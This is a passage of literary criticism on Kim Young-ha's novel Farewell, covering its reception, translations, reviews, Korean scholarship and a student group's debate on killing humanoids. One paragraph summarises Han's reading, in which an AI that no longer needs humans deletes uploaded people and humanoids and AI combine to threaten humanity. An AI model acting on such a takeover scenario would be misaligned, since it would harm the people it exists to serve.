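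By December 2022 the novel had sold over 200,000 copies. On 8 December Blossom Creative, Kim's agency, announced a contract for the film rights with Film Company Jip, whose earlier productions include *Broker*. Filmmakers had adapted Kim's fiction before, including *Memoir of a Murderer* in 2017. Nearly four years after the announcement, there seems to be no news of a director, cast or release date for *Farewell*.

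The Turkish publisher Timaş published Betül Tınkılıç's translation as *Veda* ("farewell") in September 2023, and an audiobook followed in April 2024. A Chinese translation came out in Taiwan in May 2024. No English edition seems to have been published or announced, although several of Kim's earlier books have been translated.

On Goodreads, the Turkish paperback averages 3.81 out of 5 from 406 ratings, and the Korean hardcover 3.84 from 123. The Korean edition presumably has fewer ratings because most of its buyers rate books elsewhere or not at all. The book reached Turkey at a good time. Basaran and Lee (2025), in *An Analytical Survey of Korean Literary Works Translated into Turkish*, count 58 Korean literary works published there since 2010 and find that the number rose sharply after Han Kang's *The Vegetarian* won the Man Booker International Prize in 2016.

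### The publisher's comparison with Kim's earlier novels

Independent reviews of *Farewell* are hard to find. One of the longest commentaries on it is a promotional essay by its own publisher, which Librairie Coréenne carries. In it, the publisher says that the Kim readers knew is back, but different, a claim that helps market a well-known novelist's first science fiction.

The publisher's comparison of *Farewell* with *Black Flower* (2003), Kim's historical novel about Korean migrant workers in Mexico, is partly good. In both books, events force a boy into an unfamiliar world and put him through great hardship. But the boy in *Black Flower* is an orphan, whereas Cheol has a father and a comfortable home and spends much of the novel trying to get back to them. The publisher also finds spiritual transcendence in *Black Flower* and a variation on it in *Farewell*. That seems a strong word for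 Cheol's last years, when he sits on a porch and no longer repairs his body.

According to the publisher, Kim used to write about rebels and people caught between two worlds, and has now begun to look at civilisation as a whole and more closely at death. Kim had already written about death in his first book, which is about a man who helps people kill themselves. He also held a view close to Seon's, that it would be best not to be born, long before the pandemic. In a 2008 interview, he said he was an antinatalist and had decided not to have children because life is so full of suffering.

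### Çevik's review

Çevik, an editor and journalist, reviewed the Turkish edition in *Korean Literature Now* in September 2024 and found no fault with the book. The magazine belongs to the Literature Translation Institute of Korea, a public body that promotes Korean writing abroad, so a hostile review there was unlikely.

He starts with older fears that the printing press would do away with scribes, the railway with the horse and cart, and the computer with human beings. He sees the fear that AI will end humanity as the latest version of the same worry. The comparison is less reassuring than it may sound, because the printing press did put scribes out of business.

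He then names a dozen books and films that the novel brings to mind. One of the best matches is Rousseau's *Emile*, in which an imaginary tutor raises a boy in the country to protect him from society, much as Cheol's father keeps him away from schools and germs. *The Truman Show* also suits the early chapters, although Truman leaves his artificial world on his own, while strangers drag Cheol out of his. *Frankenstein* is almost the reverse, since Frankenstein runs away from the creature he has made. *Blade Runner* is a better match than *Pinocchio* for what Cheol believes about himself.

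Çevik thinks *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* represents the novel best, but Dharma doesn't fit well as a counterpart to one of Dorothy's three companions. He enters only after the escape and already leads his own community. That makes him more like the Wizard, whom the travellers meet on their way and who turns out to be unable to send them home.

Çevik doesn't mention a closer link to Oz. In L. Frank Baum's 1900 children's book, the Tin Woodman was once an ordinary man. An enchanted axe cut off his limbs one after another, then his head, and then split his body, and each time a tinsmith replaced what he had lost. His story raises the same question about people with artificial parts as page 69 of *Farewell*. The Woodman tells it to Dorothy as the story of his own life, so he evidently thinks he survived.

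Çevik's main thesis is that one needs a story to become human. He then calls the continuing narrative the key element that defines humanity. This is a much stronger claim, because people can need something, such as food, without it defining them as human.

The early plot supports the weaker claim quite well. Cheol's life at home is pleasant and uneventful, and when he later looks back, he always begins with the morning the bird died, when his life first became unsettled. What he becomes after that depends on the camp, the escape and the people he meets.

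The stronger claim, that a story is what makes someone human, is hard to defend once Cheol loses his body. As pure consciousness on the server, he has more of a story than ever, because he spends his days putting it together from records and memories. By that claim he should now be at his most human, yet one of the Hansung students was no longer willing to call him human at this point.

Someone can be human with very little story. A newborn baby has almost none, and the narrator of *Memoir of a Murderer*, whom the publisher compares with Cheol, remains human even as he loses his.

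Çevik could reply that the story doesn't have to be in the person's own head, because he also counts what others share and remember. The baby's parents can tell its story, and the old man's victims are part of his story whether or not he recalls them. One student in the Hansung University group had a similar idea about the Korean word for a human being, *ingan*, which combines the characters for "person" and "between". On this view, being human depends on being among other people. But then Cheol would become less human as the members of his community died, and would stop being human at about the time he might qualify as the last human.

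The thesis works better if it is about who Cheol is. His story distinguishes him from any other humanoid of the same design, whether or not anyone calls him human.

### Korean scholarship

Six months after the 2020 version came out, a Korean journal published Han's *A Study on the Others of the Science and Technology Generation* (2020), which reads the book as a warning. In Han's reading, people cannot accept the humanoids, clones and robots they have made as companions, so they lock them in camps and destroy them. Humanity thereby loses its chance to develop alongside its possible successors, whom Han calls posthumans. Humanoids and artificial intelligence then combine to threaten humanity. People upload their brains to a computer network, hoping to live forever, but an AI that does not need human help will delete them.

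Han describes the deletion in the future tense, so it may be a forecast rather than an event in the plot. Either way, Han found human extinction in the 2020 version. This weakens the publisher's claim that the rewrite changed the subject completely, because the publisher cites thoughts about the species' extinction as one sign of Kim's new direction. Han agrees with the publisher about the older theme, and concludes that the book raises a heavy question about what "human" should mean.

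Han's reading doesn't fully work as a moral, since an AI that deletes people because it doesn't need them would have the same reason to do so if they had treated every humanoid kindly. Kindness might still have helped, because humanoids who lived among people as friends would be less likely to join their enemies. In the 2022 version, Cheol stays with Seon, whose body is entirely human, although he has good reason to resent humans for locking him up. But such loyalty would protect humanity only if the humanoids had some power over the AI.

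Cho (2023), in *The Heterotopia and Posthumanism of SF Novels*, focuses more on places and bodies. "Heterotopia" is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a real place, such as a prison or a cemetery, that is set apart from ordinary places and makes people question them. In Cho's reading, such a place lets Cheol discover what a Dr Choi, evidently his father, had hidden behind a human identity. He then has to face the truth in the basin where Dharma lives, and it shakes his sense of what he is.

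Cho sets the novel within a dispute about the future of the body. Radical posthumanists want to separate the mind from the body to achieve eternal life. Critical posthumanists consider this separation an illusion that spreads an old liberal ideal of the human being. The separation works in the novel, but Cho reports that Cheol finds pure consciousness unpleasant and struggles to work out again how his mind and body are related.

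In the English abstract of Cho's article, Cheol loses his body "by his will", but in the Korean abstract he loses it against his will. The Korean version is more reliable because the article itself is in Korean. The difference matters because if Cheol had wanted to leave his body and then disliked the result, this would be a fairly direct argument against the radicals' hopes. As it is, some of his discomfort may come from having had no choice. A volunteer who had prepared for years might be happier on the server, at least for a while.

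### Two likely complaints

Openly unfavourable criticism is even harder to find than independent praise, but two complaints are easy to foresee.

The novel's devices are familiar. Çevik lists a dozen earlier works as a compliment, and thinks Kim deliberately alludes to earlier works, but a less friendly critic could use the same list to call the book derivative. When the Hansung group recommended related works, one student chose two novels by Kazuo Ishiguro: *Klara and the Sun*, about an artificial companion for a child, and *Never Let Me Go*, about clones raised for their organs. Together, they come close to the situations of Min and Seon.

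The publisher's essay defends the novel by arguing that Kim's strength has always been how he treats "old problems" that countless writers have already dealt with. This concedes that the material is old, so the defence depends on the details. Some of them are very good. Clones bred for organs are common in science fiction, but Kim has an unusual one who runs exchanges in a prison camp and whose customers come back to demand refunds.

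The other complaint is that Kim's characters debate when they should act. On page 152 Seon covers suffering, birth, duty and the purpose of intelligence in a single speech, which Dharma applauds. The passage has little of the rapid pace and narrative tension that the publisher praises in the novel. It has more tension if, as seems likely, the two are arguing over whether to restart Min, because then a friend's life depends on who wins.

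One of the Hansung students enjoyed the novel enough to reread it several times, but regretted that the group had spent too little time on the plot and characters. This may be a risk with a novel that raises so many good questions.

### Five readers on whether it is murder

Four students and a professor who chose to read the novel together had their liveliest discussion about whether it is murder to destroy a humanoid that believes it is human, or one that can feel. The group is too small and self-selected to represent readers in general, but its answers show how some readers use the novel to argue about such questions.

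One student answered that killing a humanoid like Cheol would be murder. She thought people would become attached to humanoids, and recalled a novel set in Japan in which owners of robot dogs held funerals for them after the manufacturer went bankrupt and nobody could repair them. Her main reason, though, was that the victim believes itself to be human. This makes too much depend on the belief, because killing Cheol would then be murder while he was in the camp but might not be after he learned the truth, although he would lose just as much. His feelings, which she also mentioned, are a better reason because he would still have them after learning the truth.

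Another student, who counted wiping a humanoid's memory as murder, also worried that someone who destroys a humanoid in a bad mood, as one might kick over a snowman, could later be a danger to people. For this reason, the student thought society would need some restraint for its own sake. This argument for forbidding the act would apply equally to a humanoid that felt nothing.

The third called it a contract killing, arguing that humans build humanoids and supply everything they learn, including how to feel and how to kill. This seems to answer a different question about who is responsible when a humanoid kills somebody.

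Only the fourth student said no, arguing that the killing would not legally be murder because the victim is a humanoid. But a killer who mistook the humanoid for a person would be guilty of attempted murder, which the student considered no better than murder. The student also foresaw that someone who killed a human could claim to have thought the victim was a humanoid. That excuse would be hard to disprove in Kim's world, where nobody can tell the two apart by looking, so a law that protected only humans would make humans less safe too.

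The professor thought that society would have to agree on an answer, and that it would probably come to call the act murder if people formed close relationships with humanoids. He pointed out that many Koreans once ate dog meat and few objected, whereas people now want the law to punish anyone who kills a pet. He also cited Sparta, where people abandoned newborns who had something wrong with them and didn't consider it a crime. This is a plausible forecast of how the law might change, but agreement can't be what makes a killing wrong, because the Spartans agreed and the babies were still harmed.
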